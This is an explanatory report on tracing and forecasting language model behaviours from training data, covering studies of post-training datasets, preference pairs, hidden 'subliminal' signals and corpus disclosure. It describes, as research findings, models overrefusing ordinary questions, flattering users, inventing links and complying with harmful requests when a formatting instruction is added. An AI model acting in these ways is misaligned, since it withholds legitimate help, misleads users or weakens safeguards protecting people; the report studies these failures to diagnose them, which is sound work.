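Post-training data is a more promising place to look for the causes of an assistant's unwanted behaviour than the pretraining corpus, because it is far smaller and the model is trained on it last. The charter experiment by Baines and colleagues showed that a few late examples can outweigh a great deal of earlier text. Researchers have traced several odd or harmful behaviours of open assistants to particular post-training examples, and have weakened some of these behaviours by changing those examples. They nearly always noticed the behaviour before they looked for its cause in the data. Some teams have tried to predict behaviours from the data before training, with mixed results.

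### What post-training data looks like

Most open post-training data consists of example answers, which show what a good assistant would say, and preference pairs, in which one of two answers to a prompt is marked as better. Developers call training on example answers supervised fine-tuning, and it works much as pretraining does. A common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which lowers the loss

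L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻) ) ] ).

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that the same model gave it before this stage. The developer chooses the constant β, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, but the formula doesn't include the reason for the preference. If the preferred answers in a dataset are more accurate but also use more bold type, the model can lower its loss by using more bold type.

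The Allen Institute has released both example answers and preference pairs. Its Tülu 3 data includes about 940,000 example answers, according to *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). They come from many smaller datasets, each with its own purpose, such as mathematics, coding or correcting false assumptions. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes how the institute made the 378,341 preference pairs for OLMo 2. The institute collected answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and one chosen at random from the others became the rejected one. Dolci, the post-training collection for Olmo 3, contains both example answers and preference pairs.

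The institute also published checkpoints from between the training stages. If a behaviour is absent after supervised fine-tuning but present after DPO, the preference pairs are the likely cause.

### From a failure to a dataset

Murray and colleagues use the term "chunky post-training" for a side effect of combining many datasets. Each chunk is meant to teach one behaviour, but its prompts often share accidental features, and the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever those features appear. The team built one tool, SURF, to find such failures and another, TURF, to trace them to the data.

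SURF requires only a written description of an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a way to send prompts to the model. It works in rounds:

1. **Write prompts.** The program picks up to five attributes from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
2. **Score the answers.** The model under test answers each prompt, and another language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for the unwanted behaviour. A score above 70 indicates a clear failure.
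3. **Change the odds.** The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it. If two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80 share an attribute, its weight is 170. Attributes with larger weights are more likely to come up in the next round.

The team typically ran 15 of these searches in parallel, because each one tends to settle on a different kind of prompt. For Tülu 3, they examined the 75 best prompts for each behaviour. The model showed the behaviour on 97% of the prompts for refusing harmless requests, 85% of those for wrongly contradicting the user, and 47% of those for writing unnecessary code. These percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often an ordinary user would meet the same failures. The failures persisted at only slightly lower rates when the team rephrased the prompts,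 so they depended little on exact wording. Murray and colleagues also ran SURF on closed models, but TURF needs the training data.

To prepare that data for TURF, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each training answer. The program sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same thing. The tracing can be followed on one of Tülu 3's failures, its habit of producing code when someone asks a question about language in very formal words:

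1. A language model describes the failing answer without being told what was wrong with it. A second one, which has the description of the unwanted behaviour, picks out the features most responsible. Here the main feature was that the answer "provides extensive code examples".
2. The program finds the 1,000 answer descriptions in the training data that are closest in meaning to this feature.
3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions occurs among the training examples it has found.
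4. It compares these counts for the features of the failing prompt. The highest belonged to formal and elaborate vocabulary, with 831.

The team then found that the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and that 85% of those occurrences come from a single coding dataset, CodeAlpaca. So in the training data, the word was a good sign that code should follow.

A high count alone would be weak evidence because TURF doesn't compare it with how common the prompt feature is in the whole dataset. If 80% of all prompts used formal words, we should expect a count of around 800 for any kind of answer. The figures for "elucidate" are more convincing because they show that this vocabulary is concentrated in one coding dataset.

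A keyword search of the training data was enough to find the likely source of some failures. SURF found that Tülu 3 would not answer ordinary questions about the iPhone 13. A search for the phone's name turned up several training examples in which the assistant declined to give the phone's technical details. The model had apparently learned to refuse questions about this phone, instead of the intended general lesson of refusing requests for confidential information. Another failure came from only 220 prompts about the assistant's identity. They taught Tülu 3 that the Allen Institute made it, but it sometimes claimed that the institute had made other companies' models too.

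### Did the examples cause the failures?

Murray and colleagues tested this by training new models on altered data. One dataset in the Tülu 3 mix, CoCoNot, has about 11,000 prompts meant to make the assistant push back against mistaken users. Around 250 of them ask when somebody invented something they did not invent. For instance, when asked when James Watt invented the aeroplane, the assistant should reply that he didn't. Tülu 3 overgeneralised this pattern. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it, although he did.

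The team trained models with different numbers of these examples and of added examples in which the question named the right inventor and the assistant simply answered. Models trained on fewer of the original examples, or more of the added ones, denied true claims about inventions less often. All of the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, as the developers wanted.

In other runs, the team varied the number of false-invention examples with and without the rest of CoCoNot. The models generally contradicted true claims less often when the rest of CoCoNot was removed. The 250 examples were therefore only part of the cause, and someone who found only those would have underestimated the problem.

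A cleaner test used a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ends its solution to a two-part mathematics problem with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and the phrase appears in the answers to 93% of the prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2. When the team removed the phrase from all the example answers, a model trained on the edited data never used it. The habit therefore did not come from the undisclosed pretraining data of Llama 3.1, on which Tülu 3 is based. When only some of the examples contained the phrase, how often the model used it depended on the mix of examples with and without it, as expected from the counting argument.

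The team also started from patterns in the data and tested them on new prompts, which is closer to forecasting. The NuminaMath dataset makes up 6.8% of the example answers. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, occurs in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of its answers use SymPy, a program for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run SymPy, so it may invent the program's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to mathematics questions from elsewhere without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

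In a similar test, they reworded 1,500 logic questions to look like one of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for a brief answer. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model trained on different data, changed little, so the reworded questions were probably not just harder.

The example answers were a poorer guide to how strong a habit would be at the end of training. Murray and colleagues followed three habits through DPO and reinforcement learning in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Some grew stronger and others weaker, though none disappeared, and they found no simple rule that predicted the changes. Any earlier exchanges in the conversation also made the model less likely to deny a true invention, even if those exchanges showed the assistant rejecting a claim.

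### Tracing preference pairs through activations

TURF compares written descriptions of the data. Xiao and Aranguri used the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. They compared two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one from before DPO and one from after it. If the two answer a prompt differently, the change in behaviour becomes a vector:

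v_behaviour = ā(new answer) − ā(old answer),

where ā is the average activation over the tokens of the answer. Each preference pair becomes a vector in the same way:

v_pair = ā(preferred answer) − ā(rejected answer).

The researchers fed all four answers through the earlier checkpoint, so the vectors are comparable. They calculated the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high value means the pair pushes the model in roughly the direction its behaviour changed.

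This method can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. Xiao and Aranguri took random samples of real users' prompts and of preference pairs, calculated the cosine for each prompt with each pair, and grouped those with similar results. One group showed that OLMo 2 had learned to bold its headings, and another showed that it had learned to give long replies to simple greetings.

A third group was a safety failure. The earlier checkpoint almost never complied with the harmful requests in the team's test. After DPO, the model still usually refused these requests on their own, but it complied 7.63% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction about the form of the answer. Many safety tests would miss this because they present the harmful request by itself. The matching preference pairs were obviously faulty, since the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the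 rejected answer refused it.

To test whether these pairs were the cause, the researchers ranked all 378,341 pairs by how well they matched the average change on 150 prompts that triggered the failure. They then removed the top-ranked pairs and repeated DPO. In other runs, they kept those pairs but switched the labels, so that the refusal became the preferred answer. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs using gradients, as influence functions do, and by having a language model rate how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, measured on 120 prompts with 100 answers each.

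| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chance | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs identified using activations, about 8% of the dataset, cut the harmful rate by 63%, while removing 30,000 at random had little effect. This is good evidence that some of the identified pairs caused the failure. It doesn't show that all 30,000 were harmful, because removing only 3,000 pairs selected by toxicity ratings cut the rate by more than half.

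The results for switching are harder to interpret, because switching labels at random also lowered the harmful rate, from 7.63% to 4.96%. Contradictory labels may weaken everything the model learns from DPO. Switching 30,000 labels also lowered scores on school mathematics by about four points, whichever ranking the team used. Small differences between methods may be due to chance. Randomly removing 12,000 pairs gave a harmful rate of 8.18% and removing 30,000 gave 6.67%, a gap that probably reflects ordinary variation between training runs.

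Xiao and Aranguri also checked which of the 20 source models had written the preferred answers near the top of the list, and found that a few were heavily over-represented. Removing all the pairs from the worst four reduced the harmful rate to 2.33%. With a variant of the ranking that matched each pair to individual prompts, the rate fell to 1.17%.

The researchers tested only one harmful behaviour in one model family, since each test meant repeating DPO. They also could not find the failure without the finished model. The Allen Institute could have used their method to choose which pairs to remove before training OLMo 2 again, but not to predict the failure before training it the first time.

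### Forecasts from Dolci's preference pairs

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to identify what a model would learn from Dolci's preference pairs before training it on them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each of the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a set of about 65,000. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a polite refusal. Related features often occur together, so the team grouped them into 814 clusters that serve as approximate concepts.

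They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Dolci's example answers. They then ran 259,842 preference pairs through the sparse autoencoder and looked for concepts that were more common on one side:

1. **Group the pairs by subject.** Pairs belong together if their answers involve similar concepts, regardless of which answer has the concept. This keeps the grouping from deciding the result in advance.
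2. **Measure the difference.** For each pair and each concept, they calculated

   u = (features active in the preferred answer − features active in the rejected answer) / (features in the cluster).

Suppose the concept of refusing has four features, and one is active in the preferred answer and three in the rejected answer. Then u = (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. To compare the group with other subjects, the average of u over all other pairs was subtracted from its average within the group. This removes general differences, such as those that arise because preferred answers may be longer and so contain more of nearly everything. To check that the results repeat, the data were split into halves, and only results with the same sign in both were kept.

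A strongly negative result for refusals in one group predicts that DPO will make the model refuse less on that subject. The researchers also ran the analysis in reverse, choosing one kind of prompt, such as questions about speculative physics, and looking for concepts that separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

They then trained the Llama model on the pairs and compared its answers before and after. The forecasts that started from concepts in the answers accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9), compared with 58% for those that started from kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58).

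These figures are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The prompts came from Dolci, so the result shows that the model learned patterns in its training data but doesn't show that it would apply them in new situations. The researchers also measured the changes with the same kind of features they had used for the forecasts. A change in a feature doesn't directly measure what a user would notice, such as how often the assistant gives a dangerous answer.

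The safety forecast was better tested. Many of Dolci's preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, which suggested that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards. On standard safety tests with other prompts, all four trained models (Llama and Olmo models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters) complied with harmful requests more often after DPO. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general decline in refusals. The forecast gave the direction of the change but not how often the trained model would comply.

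The analysis by kind of prompt led to narrower forecasts that, after DPO, the model would flatter users more when they present speculative physics, write more fan fiction on questionable themes, get better at recognising which benchmark a question comes from, and add more links to answers on sensitive subjects. All four behaviours increased, and the links were nearly always made up.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower R² for these forecasts to the size of the clusters. Many of the kinds of prompt they identified make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to have a visible effect. They did not test this explanation by varying cluster size, so 0.1% is not a measured limit. Tülu 3 also provides evidence against a fixed limit, because its 220 identity prompts were just 0.02% of its example answers and still affected its behaviour. Those prompts may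 have been effective because hardly anything else in the data dealt with who makes language models. In Dolci, many similar prompts with ordinary answers may weaken the effect of a small cluster.

The team was less successful at showing that the four narrow habits came from the pairs they had identified. They tried several ways to keep the model from learning each habit, including removing the pairs and subtracting a score for the unwanted concept during training. The best method for each habit reduced it on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant. Fan fiction still increased after the team removed the relevant pairs. They later found a much larger cluster of similar stories among the example answers used in the earlier training stage. DPO may have strengthened a habit the model already had, in which case a forecast based only on the preference pairs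 would miss part of the cause.

### Forecasts for data that looks harmless

Unlike the faulty pairs in OLMo 2's data and Dolci, the datasets that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied in *From Data to Behavior* are ones in which a reader would see nothing wrong. Earlier researchers had told a language model to love pandas, had it continue lists of numbers, and used the lists as training data. A model trained on the lists became more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal, although the data contained only numbers. This effect is called subliminal learning. Wang and colleagues used similar datasets for New York City, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom, made of short, ordinary answers with any reference to the subject filtered out.

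Their forecasting method doesn't train the model. They run every training example through it and average the activations at the last token, which gives one vector h for each layer. While the model answers test questions, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations a:

a′ = a + αh.

If the data contains a faint common signal, the average should preserve it and the constant α should amplify it. The researchers measure how often the altered model names the panda, and this is their forecast for a model fine-tuned on the data. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, an open-weight Chinese model, in percent of answers that name the subject:

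| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too low, at 22%, when the model went on to name him almost every time. The forecast for New York City was completely wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary control data also cut that preference, to 0.8%, so the drop probably had little to do with any hidden signal. The method does not account for effects that fine-tuning has regardless of the signal, and the researchers could not explain the New York City result.

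Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to jailbreaks. Before any fine-tuning, the rate was 40.75%.

| Training data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The forecasts correctly predicted an increase in every case, but they were off by 4.0 percentage points on average. A forecast of no change would have been off by 4.2 points, so the method was barely more accurate.

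It is also doubtful whether the method always picks up something specific to the data. For the instructions that included some about safety, the unsafe rate was 47.25% when the researchers added twice the vector and 48% when they subtracted the same amount. If adding the vector made the model less safe, subtracting it should have made the model safer. Disturbing the activations in either direction may have weakened the safeguards. For the instructions without safety topics, subtracting the vector did not raise the rate in the same way.

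The choice of α makes the forecasts look better than they would be in practice. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 for each case and reported the best result, which they describe as the one from the largest α that left the model coherent. Since they did not fix α beforehand, a developer using the method on new data would have to decide which of several forecasts to believe.

The panda forecast took about 450 seconds on one processor, compared with about 2,500 for the fine-tuning, and as few as four examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise. But all the examples in these datasets carried the hidden signal. In a production mix, such examples would be scattered among ordinary ones, and their signal might be too diluted in the average to detect.

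### Tracing back compared with forecasting

The four studies started from different evidence, so their successes are not equally informative about prediction:

| Study | Starting point | What the team predicted about a newly trained model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | failures of a finished model | changing the suspected examples will weaken two habits | both weakened |
| Xiao and Aranguri | changes between two checkpoints | removing the suspected pairs will reduce harmful answers | fell from 7.63% to 2.86% |
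| Bhalla and colleagues | preference pairs and the model before DPO | many changes in concepts, weaker safeguards and four narrow habits | R² of 0.9 and 0.58; all five named changes appeared |
| Wang and colleagues | a dataset and the model before fine-tuning | four preferences and four rates of unsafe answers in Qwen3-14B | seven right in direction, some far off in size; one wrong |

Tracing has produced the better evidence about causes, since two teams changed the data and trained again. It is less useful for forecasting, because the researchers examined only patterns that had led to a failure. Murray and colleagues did not count how many equally strong accidental links in Tülu 3's data had no effect, so a developer who finds a link like the one between "elucidate" and code can't tell how likely it is to affect the model's behaviour. They also give no success rate for TURF, so we don't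 know how many of the failures found by SURF it could not explain.

Bhalla and colleagues avoided some of this selection in their correlations, which cover ordinary changes as well as alarming ones. But they chose their five named forecasts as some of the "most interesting and egregious results", so five successes out of five is not a fair measure of how often such forecasts come true. Although they could calculate the forecasts without the trained model, they reported the forecasts and results together.

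Reading the data would not have been enough in every case. A person could have recognised the faulty pairs in OLMo 2's dataset, and the language model that rated toxicity found enough of them to more than halve the harmful rate. However, the model had to be told what to look for, and its ranking was the most expensive of the three, at about $500 compared with $30 for the one based on activations. The false inventions in Tülu 3's data are also easy to see, but each example is correct by itself. The problem is that the data lacks similar questions about true inventions, which a reader checking one example at a time would probably not notice.

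Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected anything in the datasets with hidden preferences, even though Wang and colleagues had told GPT-4o about subliminal learning and which preference to look for. Their own method detected a signal in most cases, but it needed the activations of the model they were about to train. Bhalla and colleagues also needed a model, because their sparse autoencoder works on activations.

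## Would a summary, a sample or a similar corpus have been enough?

Researchers made most of the predictions so far with access to the whole corpus, but they could have made many of them with much less. A good summary, or even another developer's corpus, is often enough to forecast a model's broad abilities and its knowledge of common facts. But forecasts about one passage, one test set or one unusual habit depend on details that differ between otherwise similar corpora.

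### Where a summary is enough

BigScience published the share of each language in ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus, and these shares are a fair guide to which languages the model handles best. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2022) trained BLOOM further on xP3, a collection of tasks in the same 46 languages, to produce BLOOMZ, which follows instructions. On two multilingual tests, BLOOMZ did significantly better in languages with a lot of text in ROOTS, such as English, Spanish and French, which each make up more than 10% of the corpus. The pattern was less consistent on XWinograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, but its questions differ between languages, so some versions may be harder.

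The language shares in xP3 closely follow those in ROOTS, so this result can't show how much of the difference came from pretraining. That matters little for forecasting, since both datasets are weighted towards the same languages.

A description of how developers filtered their data can also be useful. Hugging Face's *Smol Models Research* describes FineWeb-Edu as a version of FineWeb filtered for educational content. A reader can guess from this that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu will do better on exam questions than one trained on the same amount of FineWeb. The size of the improvement is much harder to guess, and developers usually measure it by training a small model on each version.

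Sometimes the documentation names a test set. BLOOMZ's developers listed FLORES-200, a translation test that has the same sentences in hundreds of languages, among the fine-tuning data. The list was enough to make BLOOMZ's FLORES scores suspect without a search of the corpus, but it did not show how far the problem went. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ with a Llama 3.1 model that had reportedly not trained on FLORES. BLOOMZ did moderately well even in translation directions it had not trained on, mainly because it had memorized the sentences in the target language. For instance, a model that has learned to translate these sentences from French into Twi can reproduce the Twi sentences when asked to translate from German. A forecaster who distrusted only the scores for the listed directions would therefore have trusted too many of the others.

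### Languages missing from the summary

Developers described the training data of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, three older models from Google and Facebook, as English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language detector over six of the corpora used to train such models and found other languages in all of them. They estimated that the amount of non-English text ranged from 300,000 to 406 million tokens per corpus. They checked 200 of the flagged lines in each corpus by hand. In C4, all but four contained some non-English text, but in a collection of stories more than a quarter were entirely English.

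They then tested the models in more than 50 languages. In one test, a small classifier predicted each word's part of speech from a model's internal vectors. For RoBERTa, accuracy in a language correlated with how much text in that language the corpus contained (0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger). Someone who took the label "English" literally would have had reason to expect accuracy to vary only with how closely each language resembles English.

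For BERT, the correlation with the amount of text was only about 0.3, and similarity to English was an equally good predictor, so a forecaster could have done just as well without looking at BERT's corpus. T5 shows even more clearly that token counts can mislead. Its corpus contains more foreign text in total than RoBERTa's, yet T5 did worse on this test. Blevins and Zettlemoyer give two likely reasons. Foreign text made up only 0.22% of T5's corpus, compared with 0.78% of RoBERTa's. T5's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also replaces much text in non-Latin scripts with a placeholder, from which a model can't learn the language. The best forecast would have used both the amount of text and the tokenizer, which the developers of open-weight models release anyway.

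Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain any model without the foreign-language text, so they showed correlation, not causation. They doubt anyone could remove all such text from a large web corpus, because language detectors make mistakes.

Multilingual corpora can also contain languages that aren't on the official list. Piktus and colleagues came across Danish and Ukrainian while searching ROOTS. Muennighoff and colleagues looked for unlisted languages systematically, identifying the language of every sentence in a random 1% of ROOTS, about 51 million documents. Japanese made up 0.54% of the sentences, Italian 0.28%, German 0.21%, Russian 0.03% and Thai 0.006%, though none of these is among the corpus's 46 listed languages. Nearly half of the Japanese was in documents labelled as English, and some was in computer code.

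BLOOMZ could do some tasks in these unlisted languages. The table gives its average accuracy, in percent, with instructions in English:

| Test | Guessing | Listed languages | Unlisted languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 33 | 53.0 | 45.7 |
| XCOPA (choose the likely cause or effect) | 50 | 72.5 | 54.3 |
| XStoryCloze (choose the ending of a story) | 50 | 81.7 | 61.6 |
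| XWinograd (what does the pronoun refer to?) | 50 | 60.1 | 56.0 |

Someone with only the official list would have correctly predicted that BLOOMZ does worse in unlisted languages, but would have wrongly expected it to do no better than chance in all of them. It's less certain that the stray text explains the difference. If the sample is representative, BLOOM was trained on only about 20 million tokens of Thai, yet fine-tuning improved its Thai score on XNLI. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model learned some skills that don't depend on the language. They also tested whether a model could do well on XNLI without understanding the language, by measuring how many characters differ between the two sentences, but the differences were too small to explain the scores.

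A developer could prevent most of these surprises by running a language detector over the corpus and publishing all the results. Few summaries in the EU's format are likely to go that far, because the template asks only for a general description. The report *Apertus* says about 40% of the first Apertus model's pretraining data is non-English. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5, gives no such figure and says only that the data spans more than 1,000 languages and reflects how common each is on the web.

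### What a random sample can show

A fairly small sample is enough to estimate any common property of a corpus. Mendu and colleagues estimated from a million pages that 3.9% of FineWeb's pages are toxic. A random sample of 10,000 pages would have given a figure within about 0.4 percentage points of that in 95% of cases. Mistakes by the model that labelled the pages matter more than a sampling error of this size.

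Rare items are another matter. Suppose a developer releases each document with a probability of 1%. A passage that has m copies in the corpus, each in a different document, then has a chance of 1 − 0.99ᵐ of appearing in the sample at all:

| Copies in the corpus | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Chance that it contains at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
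| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column matters most for memorization, because a researcher who has only the sample can't tell that a passage is repeated unless it appears there twice. In the *Hubble* experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model began to repeat Wikipedia passages word for word when the training data contained 16 copies of them. A passage with 16 copies would appear twice in only about 1% of such samples. The developer could solve this by counting the copies in the full corpus and publishing the number next to each document in the sample.

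Samples also leave the extent of contamination unclear. If a 1% sample contains three questions from a test of 1,000, the corpus might contain 300 of the questions once each, or only those three, copied on hundreds of web pages. The first could inflate a model's score badly, while the second would hardly affect it.

For post-training data, the usefulness of a sample depends on how many examples contain the pattern. Tülu 3 has about 940,000 example answers, and a random 1% of them would contain "elucidate" about 20 times, with about 17 of those in the coding dataset that Murray and colleagues blamed for the unnecessary code. A reader who thought to check that word could spot the link. The same sample would contain only about two of the 220 prompts about the assistant's identity, and would have an 11% chance of containing none.

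### Using another corpus instead

Knowing how often a fact appears in one large web corpus is nearly as good as knowing how often it appears in another. Kandpal and colleagues, who predicted accuracy on trivia from relevant document counts, ranked the TriviaQA questions by their counts in five corpora and compared the rankings. For n questions, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

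where d is the difference between a question's positions in the two rankings. With five questions, swapping one pair of neighbours gives Σd² = 2 and a correlation of 0.9. These are the results:

| | The Pile | C4 | OpenWebText | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS (English part) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| The Pile | | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| C4 | | | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| OpenWebText | | | | 0.91 |

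OpenWebText consists of pages that people linked to on Reddit. It has 39 gigabytes of text, about a twentieth as much as the Pile, yet the questions rank in almost the same order in both. A subject that many people write about is common in almost any large collection of web pages.

We can estimate how much worse a forecast of BLOOM's accuracy would be with counts from the wrong corpus. If the logarithms of the counts also have a correlation of 0.96, and a typical question's count is ten times higher or lower than the middle one, then a count estimated from the wrong corpus will typically be off by a factor of 10^√(1 − 0.96²), or about 1.9. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points as the count rose from 10 to 10,000, or about ten points for each tenfold increase, so an error of that size would change the predicted accuracy by about three points. That is a small loss for a method that can't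 predict with much confidence whether the model will get any single question right.

Kandpal and colleagues used this similarity to study GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI never published. They counted the relevant documents for each question in OpenWebText, which was collected much as OpenAI describes for GPT-3's data, and scaled up the counts to match the size of GPT-3's corpus. Multiplying every count by the same number keeps the questions in the same order and only moves the accuracy curve sideways on a logarithmic scale, so a mistake about the size of the corpus would do little harm. GPT-3's accuracy rose with the estimated counts much as BLOOM's did with the real ones. The team put these results in an appendix because the counts might be wrong and they weren't sure of the models' sizes or whether OpenAI had fine-tuned them.

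Even a corpus may be unnecessary. Kandpal's team cite a 2022 study by Alex Mallen and others, which found that measures such as an entity's popularity on Wikipedia also correlated highly with accuracy.

These results considerably weaken the argument that developers must disclose the exact corpus so that outsiders can predict how well a model recalls common facts. They probably don't extend to the rarest facts. Kandpal's method drops questions with no relevant documents, so the correlations are unlikely to reflect facts that appear in one corpus but not another. A substitute corpus also has to be recent enough, since one collected in 2020 can't help estimate what a model's training data contains about an event in 2025.

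A similar corpus does little to help predict verbatim repetition, because the number of copies of a passage depends on how the developer processed the text. The Pile and its deduplicated version would give similar rankings for trivia, but a notice that occurs hundreds of times in the Pile may occur only once in the deduplicated version.

Corpora differ just as unpredictably in which test questions they contain. RedPajama contains every COPA question, while the Pile contains hardly any. A single web page or code repository can contain a complete test, so a corpus may contain the whole test or none of it depending on whether the developer's crawl included that one source, whereas one more page barely changes a count of documents about Dante.

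Post-training data differs even more between developers. Tülu 3 refused ordinary questions about the iPhone 13 because of a handful of examples in its training mix, and researchers could not have found that cause by studying another developer's dataset.

### Trying out a corpus on small models

One way to predict which of two corpora will produce the better model is to train a small model on each and compare their scores. There is no need to decide which properties of the text matter. *DataDecide* (2025) tests this method with models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on each of 25 corpora using up to 100 billion tokens. The study produced more than 30,000 checkpoints and measured how accurately the small models predicted which corpora would give the best results at 1 billion parameters on ten tasks.

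Twenty-five corpora give 300 possible pairs, and a coin toss would pick the better corpus in about half of them. A small experiment's advantage over chance depends on the task. Predicting the better corpus took much less computing for the exam questions in MMLU and ARC than for HellaSwag. For some tasks, including SocialIQA, which is about social situations, the better corpus was hard to predict at every size.

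An outsider could run such an experiment with a random sample of the corpus. A hundred billion tokens, about 1.7% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, would be enough to train the small models, though a sample of that size would contain far fewer duplicates than the full mix. A summary would not be enough, because it wouldn't include the text needed for training.

The method has only a narrow range of proven uses. The largest models in *DataDecide* are very small by current standards, and its ten tasks measure ability, not unwanted behaviour. Small runs can also badly underestimate an effect on behaviour, as they did in the experiment by Minder and colleagues. A developer who looked only at the small runs in that experiment might have dropped the idea of adding comments to the training documents.

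### Counts without the text

Query access would have been enough for much of the work on test sets, because the researcher already has the questions and only needs to check whether they occur in the training data. It would also have been enough for Razeghi's comparison of multiplication accuracy with how often the numbers appear, and for the word-probability formula of Michaelov and colleagues, who used infini-gram counts. Kandpal's method needs slightly more, because the query system would have to count documents that mention two entities under any of their names.

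Counts can mislead when the surrounding text changes their meaning. Xu and colleagues found that most copies of the GSM8K questions in Common Crawl came with deliberately wrong solutions. Someone who only counted the questions would have missed this and expected inflated scores.

A greater limitation is that the researcher has to know what to ask. Researchers had no reason to query the word "elucidate" or a telephone directory's web pages until they saw a failure or an odd spike in the data. WIMBD's audits, the search for repeated passages and the analysis of preference pairs all depended on having the text. To learn what caused a behaviour, researchers also had to alter the data and train again, though this doesn't always require the developer's corpus. The *Hubble* team learned how repetition affects memorization by training its own models on public text, and others can apply the result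 to any corpus in which they can count how often a passage is repeated.

Outsiders also have to trust the replies to membership queries, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, only someone with the training data can verify them. Questioning the model is a poor substitute, because a model may fail to repeat a text it was trained on and may complete one it wasn't. A written assurance is weaker still. Shen and colleagues list documentation of the developer's processing as the minimum for someone who wants an assurance that test questions are not in the training data. Olmo 3's developers could honestly have given such an assurance after running the first version of their cleaning program, but it would have been wrong, because an error had caused the program to miss contamination from SQuAD.

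Unlimited count queries would let outsiders recover text from the corpus, which a secretive developer probably wouldn't accept. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and someone knows how a page in the corpus begins. They could try each token as the next one, keep one that still gives a count above zero, and repeat. Recovering 500 tokens would take at most about 25 million queries, or roughly six days at infini-gram's speed of about 20 milliseconds per query. A developer could limit the number of queries or, as Marone and Van Durme proposed, publish a filter that confirms only pieces of 50 characters, which are much harder to guess than single tokens.

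### SmolLM3's summary beside its corpus

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on 11 trillion tokens of public data. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) follows the EU template and links to datasets that anyone can download. Readers can therefore compare what they could predict about the model's behaviour from the summary and from the training text.

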